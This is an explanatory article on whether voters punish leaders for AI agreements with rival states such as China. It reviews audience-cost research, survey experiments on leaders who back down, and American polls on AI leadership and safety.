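# Do voters punish leaders for cooperating with rivals on AI?

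## What it means for voters to punish a leader for cooperating

A cooperation penalty is the approval or votes that a leader loses by cooperating with a rival state instead of competing with it. It matters for AI because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, are rivals, and each might accept limits together with the other that it would never accept alone. An AI agreement is any arrangement between states to limit, slow, test or share information about AI, from a crisis hotline to a binding treaty. Leaders may refuse one because they distrust the other side or want to keep a military lead, but also because they expect voters to punish them for agreeing to it.

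In its strongest form, the worry is that a president is easier to blame for signing an agreement with China than for continuing to race. Signing is a public decision that voters can trace to the president. If China cheats, opponents can call the president naive. If China complies and still gains ground, they can call the president a weak negotiator. If the agreement prevents an accident, voters will seldom give the president credit for it. Harm from racing is harder to blame on the president, because it may come years later, through a private company or a foreign laboratory, and the president can always say that China would not have stopped either. So a president could believe that an agreement would make the country safer and still decline to sign it.

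Politicians do talk in these terms. In September 2026 President Donald Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI, saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Three days earlier the Democratic leader in the Senate, Chuck Schumer, had accused Trump of "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race." But Schumer was objecting to sales of advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). That same week seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on AI safety. At least among politicians, the charge of softness seems to depend on what the rival receives, and a safety deal does not automatically attract it, though voters may not make the same distinction.

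### From a deal to a lost vote

A president can lose votes over an agreement only if voters hear of it, dislike it, blame the president for it, and care about it enough, compared with prices, jobs and other issues, to vote differently.

Suppose that in March, eight months before an election, a president signs an agreement under which American and Chinese companies test their strongest AI models to a common standard. The news gets two days of coverage, and many voters miss it. Some who hear about it think common tests are a good idea. Some who dislike the agreement blame the companies that lobbied for it. Most of those who do blame the president were already going to vote for the other party, or care more about other issues, such as their rent.

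As a hypothetical example, if 60% of voters hear of the agreement, 40% of those dislike it, half of those blame the president, and one in ten of those switches sides, the president loses 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.012, or 1.2% of voters. A poll that described the agreement to everyone might still find 40% opposed, because it would measure views of the policy rather than changed votes. The loss in approval would be somewhere between the two figures, since people can think less of a president and still vote the same way.

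A 1.2% penalty is enough to lose a close election, but the calculation behind it is too simple. It leaves out voters the agreement wins over, so the net effect could be zero or even a gain. It also treats the steps as separate, when an opponent with money for advertising can affect all of them at once by telling more people about the deal, presenting the worst version of it, and making the issue matter more to them on election day (political scientists call this salience).

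Leaders can partly control whether voters hear about cooperation. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described American officials proposing that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, while Trump publicly dismissed the need for new guardrails. On the day the two governments announced a channel for such incidents, Trump told reporters that the United States should not cooperate with China on AI. Voters who relied on Trump's statements would not have known there was a deal to object to.

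### Kinds of agreement, and with whom

Voters may treat a hotline and a ban very differently, because the two ask very different things of a country.

Dialogues and hotlines are the least demanding forms of cooperation. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's May announcement that the two governments would hold talks, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covered the incident channel that followed in September. Neither step required anyone to stop building anything, so an opponent would have to argue that talking is itself a concession.

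Shared testing standards affect what companies do. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* (2026) reproduces a letter in which the seventeen senators wanted talks to cover standards for development and testing, monitoring of models, human control over autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying that both sides comply. Verification could help a president at home by addressing the fear of being cheated, but it could also give opponents a new reason to attack the president if it let China see into American laboratories.

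Limits on military use can be strict, or so vague that they give voters little to judge. In November 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government explained how this would work.

The charge of losing the race best fits a mutual slowdown, because the leading country gives up some of its speed. The senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will reject any deal on the pace of development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use the threat of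 throttling to bring China to a mutual deal. If Salib is right, a president could not sell a slowdown to Americans as a way of keeping the permanent lead that Trump has promised.

The most far-reaching proposal is a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically everything. A ban would rule out one of the goals of AI development, rather than change its pace as a slowdown would. The White House said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," so some Americans may think a poll question about banning superintelligence refers to the chatbots they already use.

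Countries may also reach agreements in sequence. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council that countries start with something they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then build a global alert system. Under that plan, voters would first judge an agreement that hardly anyone opposes, so their approval would be poor evidence of how they would react to a slowdown in AI development.

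Who a leader cooperates with matters as much as what they agree to. Many pollsters ask whether the country should work with its allies or with "other countries" on AI, without mentioning China. But cooperation with allies can be a way of competing with China. One bill before Congress in September 2026 would have had American officials work with allied suppliers to keep chipmaking equipment from Chinese manufacturers. Someone who supports that bill can truthfully tell a pollster that they favour international cooperation on AI, so that answer doesn't show whether they would forgive a president for signing an agreement with Xi.

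### Audience costs

Political scientists have studied a related question for three decades under the name "audience costs". The standard reference, James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), models an international crisis as a war of attrition, a contest of endurance in which each leader can at any point attack, give way or raise the stakes. A leader who gives way incurs audience costs, which grow the longer the two sides have faced each other in public.

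Fearon separated this from the loss a leader takes by conceding the issue at stake. Snyder and Borghard (2011) quote the distinction in *The Cost of Empty Threats*: the loss from conceding is the same whenever the leader concedes, and the crisis adds costs of its own. Leaving aside physical costs and the risk of accidental war, a leader who gives way at time *t* loses *c* + *a*(*t*), where *c* is the fixed loss from the concession and *a*(*t*) is the audience cost, which rises with *t*.

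The growing penalty for backing down can be useful to a leader. Leaders who let it build in public show the other side that the threat is serious, and may reach a point where backing down would be worse for them than fighting. Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience, typically a democracy, is less likely to back down, and that democracies can signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

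Later researchers often use the term more narrowly, for the approval a leader loses at home by making a public threat or commitment and not carrying it out. A cooperation penalty is the approval a leader loses because of the deal itself. A president who signs an AI agreement without ever having threatened China can lose approval this way despite breaking no promise. In Fearon's terms, this loss is the domestic part of *c*. Experiments that find voters disapprove of empty threats therefore do not show that voters would disapprove of a hotline with China.

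Snyder and Borghard insist on this separation. They accept that a hawkish public may punish a leader for a weak policy, but say this has little to do with audience costs. In international crises since 1945, they found hardly any cases in which audience costs mattered, and none in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Publics cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether leaders did what they had said. If that holds for AI, the content of an agreement and voters' existing views of China would matter more than what the president had said beforehand.

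They also argue that the public cares about national honour even without an explicit threat. They compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, and cite the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that a person who is publicly invited to play and declines has already played. If voters see AI as a race that China has invited the United States to run, a president might look weak for staying out of it, even without breaking a threat.

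Having a rival does not necessarily make the audience harsher, either. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) fitted a model of crisis behaviour to monthly records of military disputes between 1993 and 2007, and estimated the audience costs that would explain each country's behaviour. Countries with a long-standing rival had smaller estimated costs for backing down, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that democratic voters may give leaders some leeway in such disputes. Estimated costs were larger in countries with a free press, which fits the idea that voters must hear of something before they can punish it. These estimates come from how states behaved in military disputes rather than from surveys of voters, and an AI agreement need not involve a dispute.

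A leader can suffer both kinds of loss. A president who promises never to slow down and then signs a slowdown could lose support both for making the deal and for breaking the promise. Vague language offers some protection. Snyder and Borghard note that leaders usually leave themselves loopholes, and a president who has ruled out "brakes" on AI can say that an incident channel is not a brake. Audience costs could also help sustain an agreement, because a leader who has publicly committed to it may lose support for abandoning it.

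### What surveys can measure

Researchers cannot tell from past deals alone how large a cooperation penalty is. A leader who expects a heavy one does not sign, so the worst penalties may never be seen. Snyder and Borghard describe the same difficulty with audience costs, because if leaders avoid bluffs they would be heavily punished for abandoning, nobody can observe the punishment that deterred them. This is a large part of why researchers turn to surveys, where they can ask people about deals that no leader has been willing to make.

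An ordinary poll puts the same question to a sample chosen to resemble the population. It can show what share of people backed a testing agreement with China, as the pollster worded it, in the week of the poll, but not by itself why they backed it or how they would respond to a president who signed it. Some pollsters use a forced-choice question, which makes people pick between two stated positions, such as slowing down together with China or staying ahead of it. The answers show which way people lean, but don't identify those who would like both or have never thought about either.

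In a survey experiment, the researcher gives randomly chosen groups different texts. One group might read that the president signed an agreement with China, and another that the president rejected it and pressed ahead with AI. Both groups then rate the president. Because the groups are random, they are alike on average in party, age and everything else, so the researcher can attribute a difference in ratings to the texts. If 48% approve in the first group and 54% in the second, the estimated cooperation penalty is six percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, chance could shift that figure by roughly four points either way, so a gap of six is probably real, but a gap of three could be due to chance.

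The experimental design gives more certainty about causes but is less realistic. Everyone in the experiment hears about the deal because the researcher has just told them. They don't see opponents attacking it or allies defending it, and no other news competes for their attention. The president is often fictional. A rating given a minute after reading a paragraph is also different from a vote cast eight months later.

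In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two proposals shown side by side, then do the same with several more pairs. Many features of the proposals vary at random. The partner might be China or Britain, the agreement might create a hotline or require a pause, and inspectors might or might not check compliance. To measure the effect of inspection, the researcher compares how often people choose proposals with and without it, averaging over the other features. If people choose 57% of the proposals with inspection and 43% of those without, inspection adds 14 percentage points. The same comparison shows how much support a proposal loses when the partner is China instead of an ally, which a general question about international cooperation can't measure.

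Respondents only compare proposals with each other, so a proposal can win most of its pairings even if most people would rather do without it. An average can also hide the difference between a minority who care intensely and a majority who barely mind. Researchers can get closer to an election by having people choose between candidates, listing each one's position on an AI agreement alongside positions on taxes and health care. Respondents then have to weigh the agreement against other things they want, though they still know about it only because the survey lists it.

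## Experiments on leaders who back down or concede to a rival

Most experiments on leaders and rivals test Fearon's theory of audience costs, so the leader in them usually faces a military crisis, which is quite different from signing an AI agreement. But the experiments show how people judge a leader who declines to confront a rival, and a few test compromises and offers as well as threats.

### Empty threats

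*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) gave the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. Survey respondents read a story in which one country invades its neighbour. In one version the American president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another he threatens to use force but sends no troops. In both versions the invader conquers the neighbour and no Americans fight, so any difference in the president's ratings must come from the threat and the failure to carry it out. Respondents rated the president lower when he backed down. Tomz also varied the invader's strength and motives and the American interests at stake, and found this cost across a wide range of conditions. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, damaged credibility and general incompetence.

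The size of the drop depends on what the president said. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, ran a similar experiment with 10,400 Americans in 2006. Each person read a single story. When the president had said the United States would stay out, about 40% approved of how he handled the crisis. Approval was 25% when he did nothing after saying the United States would not tolerate the invasion, and 16% when he did nothing after saying the American military would protect the smaller country. The audience cost was therefore about 15 percentage points after the vague threat and 24 after the specific one.

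Between a quarter and a third of respondents neither approved nor disapproved, and backing down swayed some of them too. Disapproval rose from 25% for the president who stayed out to 61% for the one who made a specific threat and didn't carry it out.

Tomz found that voters punished a leader for backing down no more when he had moved troops as well as made a threat than when he had only made a threat. The punishment increased only once fighting had begun. Trager and Vavreck showed that a president can increase it with words alone. If this carries over to AI, a president who says that America will "lead" has more room to negotiate than one who pledges never to accept a limit on training new models.

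These figures are ratings of how a president handled one crisis, so a 24-point drop in the experiment probably means a much smaller loss of votes in an election.

### Broken promises and unwelcome threats

Tomz compared a president who backs down from a threat with one who stays out. Because the first president both made a threat and failed to carry it out, the comparison cannot show which of these people object to. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) designed an experiment to separate the two in *Decomposing Audience Costs*. They call the loss from making the threat at all a belligerence cost and the loss from breaking one's word an inconsistency cost.

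Separating the two takes a third president, who makes the threat and carries it out. Let *S* be approval of the president who makes no threat and stays out, *B* approval of the one who threatens and backs down, and *F* approval of the one who threatens and follows through. Then:

audience cost = *S* − *B* = (*S* − *F*) + (*F* − *B*)

The term *S* − *F* is the belligerence cost, and *F* − *B* is the inconsistency cost. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, because part of the apparent punishment for a broken promise was a reaction to the threat itself.

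How much voters punish a leader for inconsistency or for belligerence depends on whether they are hawks, who favour force and competition, or doves, who favour diplomacy. In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs* (2018), Brutger and Kertzer found that hawks worry about the damage inconsistency does to the country's reputation, while doves worry just as much about the damage from belligerence and intervention. A president who makes an empty threat can therefore lose support among hawks for not following through and among doves for making the threat at all.

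These findings come mostly from Americans. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated Kertzer and Brutger's experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. In all seven countries, people rated leaders lower for making an empty threat than for making no threat. The supplement, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, reports an average drop of 0.66 points on a seven-point scale among 14,183 people, with drops ranging from 0.29 in India to 0.91 in Germany. The average drop is about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread.

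The American drop was 0.64 points among 2,012 people, less than half the 1.36 points that Kertzer and Brutger had found among 451. The later survey differed slightly in that it did not name the president's party. But the smaller figure is probably the better guide, because large effects in small experiments often shrink when researchers repeat them with more people.

Belligerence costs were less consistent across countries. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues found that even the direction of the effect varied, so a threat could lower a leader's approval in one country and raise it in another. They also found that hawks and doves punished empty threats about equally overall, and differed only when the penalty was split into its two parts. It is therefore unsafe to assume that voters in general dislike a leader who talks tough about a rival.

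William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis offer a third explanation in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019). They argue that the stories in earlier experiments mixed several reasons for disapproval, and that people mainly punish a leader who looks incompetent. One of them summarized the work in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, and wrote that earlier research overestimates audience costs. If they are right, a president who promised to beat China and then signed an agreement could limit the damage by getting a deal that looked well negotiated.

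### Three presidents and a missing fourth

The arithmetic of the split applies to AI as well. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Approval of a president who... | signs an AI agreement with China | races |
|---|---|---|
| never promised to beat China | 50% | 54% |
| promised to beat China | 40% | 46% |

Among these presidents, one never promised anything and signs (50%), another promised to win but signs (40%), and a third promised to win and races (46%). The audience cost is the 10-point difference between the first two (50 − 40). Under Kertzer and Brutger's split, 4 of those points come from having made the promise (50 − 46) and 6 from breaking it (46 − 40).

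The cooperation penalty is measured against the fourth president, who made no promise and races, so none of those figures is the penalty. With 54% approving of that president, the penalty for signing is 54 − 50 = 4 points.

The fourth president also changes what the 6 points mean. These voters prefer racing to signing, and they take 4 points off a president for signing even when signing breaks no promise. If the promise does not change their view of racing itself, the broken promise accounts for only 6 − 4 = 2 points. With only three presidents, all 6 points would have been attributed to the broken promise, making consistency look three times as important.

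Now suppose that voters prefer the agreement, and that only 46% approve of the fourth president. A president who made no promise then gains 4 points by signing. But the president who promised to win still does better by racing, with 46% approval compared with 40% for signing. That president could not assume that signing was safe just because a poll found majority support for an agreement.

### Backing down compared with fighting

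Trager and Vavreck found a similar trap in a second experiment, with 2,500 registered voters in October 2008. They compared backing down with every other way a crisis can end, including a lost war. In both of their war scenarios, the American campaign lasts twelve months and more than 4,000 American troops die. The troops drive the invader out in one scenario and fail in the other.

Approval was highest when the president made a threat and the foreign government withdrew. A president who went to war had 55% approval after winning and 40% after losing. One who stayed out had 35%, and one who backed down had 24%, the lowest. The 5-point gap between losing a war and staying out could be due to chance, but the 16-point gap between losing a war and backing down is too large for that. A president who had made a specific threat therefore kept more approval by fighting and losing than by backing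 down.

Under Kertzer and Brutger's formula, these figures imply that how much people seem to care about a broken promise depends, oddly, on how well things would have gone had the president kept it. The audience cost is 35 − 24 = 11 points. If the president follows through and loses the war, the belligerence cost is 35 − 40 = −5, a gain, and the inconsistency cost is 40 − 24 = 16. If the president wins, these two costs are −20 and 31. For AI, voters would have to judge a president who signed an agreement against an imagined race whose result nobody knows.

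Trager and Vavreck note that even if most people tell a pollster on the eve of a war that they would prefer peace, they would not necessarily think better of a president who had threatened war and then chose peace. Pollsters often miss this distinction. Similarly, people could support an AI agreement and still think less of a president who signed one after promising victory.

Racing on AI is only loosely comparable to fighting a war. A lost war has a death toll and an end date, but a president who races on AI may leave office before anyone can tell whether it was a mistake. That makes keeping a promise to race even safer for a president than keeping a promise to fight. However, few voters may remember a promise about AI as clearly as they would a threat of war.

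*Backing Out or Backing In*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, compares presidents who threatened to fight but stayed out of a conflict with presidents who promised to stay out but went in. It reports that both lost support, though those who backed out of a threat lost more, partly because people treated new information differently in the two cases. If AI works the same way, a president who signed an agreement and later abandoned it would lose some approval, but less than one who promised to win the race and then signed, so public commitment would help hold an agreement together only weakly.

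### Compromises and failed offers

In Trager and Vavreck's scenarios, the foreign government either gives in completely or takes everything it wanted. Real agreements usually fall between the two, but Trager and Vavreck left the question of how voters judge a compromise for later work. Gottfried and Trager (2016) studied that question in *A Preference for War*, using an experiment on presidential approval after compromises and wars.

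They found that in certain conflicts people judge a settlement by whether it is fair. A president who wants to maximise approval should seek an equal division of whatever is in dispute and be willing to gamble when the rival offers less. Suppose a rival offers 40% of a disputed territory, and war would bring a 40% chance of winning all of it and a 60% chance of getting nothing. Leaving aside the costs of war, the two options are worth the same on average. A president who cared only about approval would still choose war, because people would see the 40% offer as unfair.

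An equal division is hard to define for AI. If both countries accept the same ceiling on the computing power they use to train models, their obligations are identical, but the leading country gives up its lead. If each country instead freezes at its current level, the leader keeps its lead and the other side has reason to call the deal unfair. Under a shared ceiling, an American president would probably emphasize the equal obligations, and opponents would emphasize the lost lead. Gottfried and Trager's result suggests that a good deal of approval could depend on which comparison voters made.

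Aggressive rhetoric from the foreign leader also raised the approval a president could expect from war and lowered the approval from a compromise, even when the compromise divided the disputed good in the same way. An estimate made during a friendly summit of the penalty for cooperation might therefore be too low a month later, after a hostile speech in Beijing.

Davies and Johns (2016), in *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, come closest to testing whether the public punishes a government for being too soft. They asked people in Britain to judge their government's handling of a country that was beginning to acquire nuclear weapons and seemed to threaten British security. In some cases the government offered the country a reward for changing course, and in others it took a more hawkish line. The policy then either worked or failed.

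Success was generally more popular than failure, but people were more forgiving of a failed hawkish policy than of a failed inducement. Davies and Johns think this helps explain why governments avoid offering inducements.

How much this should deter a leader depends on how likely each policy is to succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of people approve of either policy if it works. If it fails, 40% approve of a government that applied pressure and 30% approve of one that offered an inducement. Pressure that works 40% of the time has an expected approval of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48%. An inducement that works 60% of the time has the same expected approval, 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48%. Here the inducement has to be 20 percentage points more likely to succeed to earn the leader the same approval, so a cautious leader who is unsure of the odds will choose pressure.

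This supports part of the worry about AI agreements, that a president would suffer badly if China cheated. It doesn't support the idea that voters punish cooperation itself, because the extra penalty fell on cooperation that failed. An inducement also gives the other side something in the hope of changing its behaviour, whereas many AI agreements would place the same duty on both countries, and either could stop complying if it found the other cheating. Voters might be more forgiving of a deal that allowed this. Inspections could make failure less likely, but they could also make it more visible when it happened.

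### What people in the other country see

Audience costs can help a leader in negotiations only if the other side knows about them. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested this with 1,404 Americans in October 2025 in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*. Respondents read a story set in 2035 in which Country A objects to an American military base in a neighbouring country. In some versions, Country A's leader threatens to remove the base by force, and in others the leader makes no threat. The United States keeps the base, and Country A does nothing. Country A is a democracy in some versions and a dictatorship in others.

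Respondents then said whether they thought the people of Country A approved of how their leader had handled the situation. The share who thought so was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The drop was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, a difference that could be due to chance. Threats also worked as signals, since respondents who had read about one were more likely to expect an attack before they learned how the crisis ended. The increase was 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship.

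The 28.6 points measure what Americans believe about foreigners, and because Country A is fictional, that belief can't be checked against its citizens' views. The figure is larger than the 11 to 24 points that Trager and Vavreck found when Americans judged their own president, but the scenarios differ too much to show that people overestimate the disapproval leaders face abroad. Fearon expected democracies to have an advantage, but these respondents did not see one. They may be right, since survey experiments in China have also found disapproval of leaders who back down.

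If officials in Beijing reason like these respondents, they would find an American president's offers to negotiate less believable after that president had promised to win the AI race. The same belief could help a president who had publicly committed to an agreement, since Chinese officials would expect voters to punish that president for leaving it. But the respondents were ordinary Americans recruited online, and national leaders may think differently. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy threatened on television to turn back Soviet ships, but Takei and colleagues cite the historian Marc Trachtenberg's evidence that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did not seriously consider American domestic politics.

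### Objections from history

Snyder and Borghard, who found hardly any audience costs in crises since 1945, doubt that the experiments describe real politics. Respondents read a short story with very few facts, one of which is that the president failed to carry out a threat. Snyder and Borghard argue that this draws attention to the failure more than ordinary news coverage may. The criticism fits Trager and Vavreck's survey, which kept respondents from forgetting the details of the crisis by repeating them in a bulleted list at the top of each page of questions, a reminder that voters don't have.

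A second objection is that leaders rarely make the kind of threat the experiments describe. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which a threat committed a leader to anything new. Leaders were usually vague about what they would do and when, and the few who issued clear ultimatums almost always meant to fight. A leader who has been vague can excuse a retreat in many ways, for example by saying that the threat did not cover what the rival did, that the rival gave something up elsewhere, or that the response will come later.

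In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, a president who said the United States would not tolerate an invasion, without saying what it would do, still lost about 15 points by doing nothing. That loss was a little over a third smaller than the loss after a specific threat, so vagueness gave the president useful but incomplete protection.

Excuses for backing down do not always help a leader. Trager and Vavreck found that audience costs did not fall when the president said that force was not in the national interest at this time and that the country would use diplomatic pressure instead. According to Snyder and Borghard, however, the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made backing down the prudent choice. These results are compatible, because only the second president gave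 people a reason for the change of mind. A president who had promised to win the AI race might therefore do better by signing an agreement after a serious accident, or after worrying results from a safety test, than by saying only that circumstances now favour diplomacy.

Researchers disagree most about whether voters care about a leader's consistency apart from the policy itself. Snyder and Borghard argue that people punish a leader for abandoning a threat mainly when they agreed with the threat. In Tomz's experiment, however, the audience cost remained high after he accounted for respondents' views on the policy. The historical record fits Snyder and Borghard's view better. They cite the Suez crisis of 1956, when a democratic government backed down from a clear ultimatum and its public did not punish it. The public did punish the leader in the Iran hostage crisis, but they argue that where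 audience costs appear, the public was usually hawkish before the leader made any threat. This makes it hard to tell whether people were punishing the inconsistency or the policy.

Defenders of the theory reply that history is a biased sample, because leaders avoid the bluffs that would hurt them most. Snyder and Borghard think this reply goes too far, because the theory only works if leaders run some risk of punishment. Leaders do sometimes get caught bluffing, so some of the consequences should be visible.

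Evidence about how long leaders stay in office makes large electoral effects harder to believe. Trager and Vavreck cite work by the political scientists Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found that democratic leaders who won a war or stayed out of a crisis could not expect to stay in office longer than those who lost a war. This could reflect selection bias, if leaders pick wars whose loss they can survive, or it could mean that foreign crises have little effect on elections.

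Both sides can be partly right. People rate a leader lower for an empty threat when someone shows them the threat and the retreat together, and this finding has held up in seven countries. In real politics, an opponent has to show voters that contrast while the president offers reasons for the change. Opponents of an AI agreement would find this easier with a clip of the president promising never to slow down than with a vague remark about American leadership.

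### From threats to AI agreements

None of these experiments involves a president cooperating with China on AI. Even the president's decision to stay out of someone else's war is different from accepting limits that a rival also accepts.

The experiments are better evidence about what would raise or lower a penalty for cooperating than about whether one exists. Specific promises to win, terms that looked unequal, or a deal that visibly failed would probably raise it, and new information that justified the change would probably lower it. The experiments don't test whether voters would punish a president who made no promise and signed a fair agreement that worked.

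An experiment could test this directly by turning the table of four presidents into four stories. *Trade Rage* (Casler and Clark, 2021) already contains most of the necessary parts. Its stories about tariff threats varied the other country (China, Canada or unnamed) and the president's party (Democrat, Republican or unstated). Replacing tariffs with AI limits, and naming China in some stories and an ally in others, would show how much of any penalty depends on which country the partner is.

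Such an experiment would be difficult because it would need so many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a cooperation penalty of 4 percentage points, researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group, or 10,000 for the four presidents. That is roughly the size of Trager and Vavreck's first experiment. Isolating a 2-point penalty for inconsistency, like the one in the invented example, requires comparing two differences and would take nearly 20,000 people in each group. A survey of ordinary size could find a large penalty for signing with China but could easily miss one big enough to decide a close election.

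## American polls on AI agreements and on competing with China

The experiments on backing down used scenarios about invasions and nuclear programmes rather than AI, so the most direct evidence of what Americans think about AI comes from polls. In 2025 and 2026, pollsters mostly asked whether the United States should lead in AI, or whether it should accept slower development for the sake of safety. They less often asked about working with other countries, and when they did, they seldom named China. Almost all of the polls measure support for a policy rather than approval of a president who carries it out.

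### Wanting to lead

Pollsters get very different figures when they ask how much American leadership in AI matters. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). In spring 2025 the research institute RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6 (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). In a 2025 survey by the polling company Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an organization that promotes American competitiveness in technology, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety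 and Data Security*).

The polls agree more than these figures suggest, because they offered people different answer choices. Another 34% of Pew's respondents called leadership somewhat important, so 77% attached at least some importance to it, about the same as Gallup's 79%. In RAND's poll, 37% gave leadership the top score of 10, not far from Pew's 43%. So roughly three-quarters of Americans want their country ahead in AI, and about four in ten care a great deal. A president who signed an agreement that lost the United States its lead would have most to fear from those four in ten.

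Republicans and older Americans are more likely to care about leading in AI. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called leadership extremely or very important, as did 56% of people aged 65 or over and 26% of people under 30. Older Americans vote at higher rates than young ones, so voters probably care about leading somewhat more than adults as a whole do.

RAND concluded that the public sees winning the AI race as a top national priority, but its question doesn't quite support that, because respondents could also have given a 10 to any number of other goals. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about several goals from 24 to 28 September 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most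 Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which came last of the six goals that Ortutay and Sanders mention. Answers on human control, workers and innovation were similar across parties, but Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, notes that the parties differed more on competition with other countries.

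Many Americans also doubt that their country is ahead. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were level, and 33% weren't sure. Opinion was more even in YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a poll of 1,068 adult citizens from 18 to 22 May. It found that 48% rated American AI research above average and 48% said the same of Chinese research. An opponent who accused a president of giving away America's lead would therefore have to convince many voters that the United States was ahead. But people who think China is ahead might object to a freeze at current levels because it would keep the United States in second place.

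### Safety against speed

Most Americans favor caution when pollsters ask them to choose between safer AI and faster AI. In Gallup's survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. The result is easier to trust because SCSP, which wants the United States to win the technology competition, had no obvious reason to want it.

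A later poll found even more support for safety rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

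AP-NORC asked only about the pace of AI development in the United States, not about a trade-off. 64% called the pace too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast". The gap between the parties is wider than in Gallup's survey, perhaps because Republicans find it easier to support a safety rule than to say American companies are moving too quickly.

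Fox News polled registered voters from 12 to 15 December 2025 (full results in Fox News, 2025). Eight in ten favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks to the United States, while two in ten favoured moving rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). In a second Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

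Other polls found similar views. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) summarizes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which most voters wanted new rules for AI. TIME had already reported in 2024 that a large majority of voters were sceptical of racing China to build more powerful AI without domestic regulation.

The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026 about a more serious consequence than slower development. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, according to Swartz (2026), *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In the firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, majorities in each party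 supported stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally.

### Why Politico found a split

A September 2026 Politico poll seems to contradict all this. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split over whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind. Many respondents, particularly Trump voters, also prioritized keeping a lead over other countries, including China.

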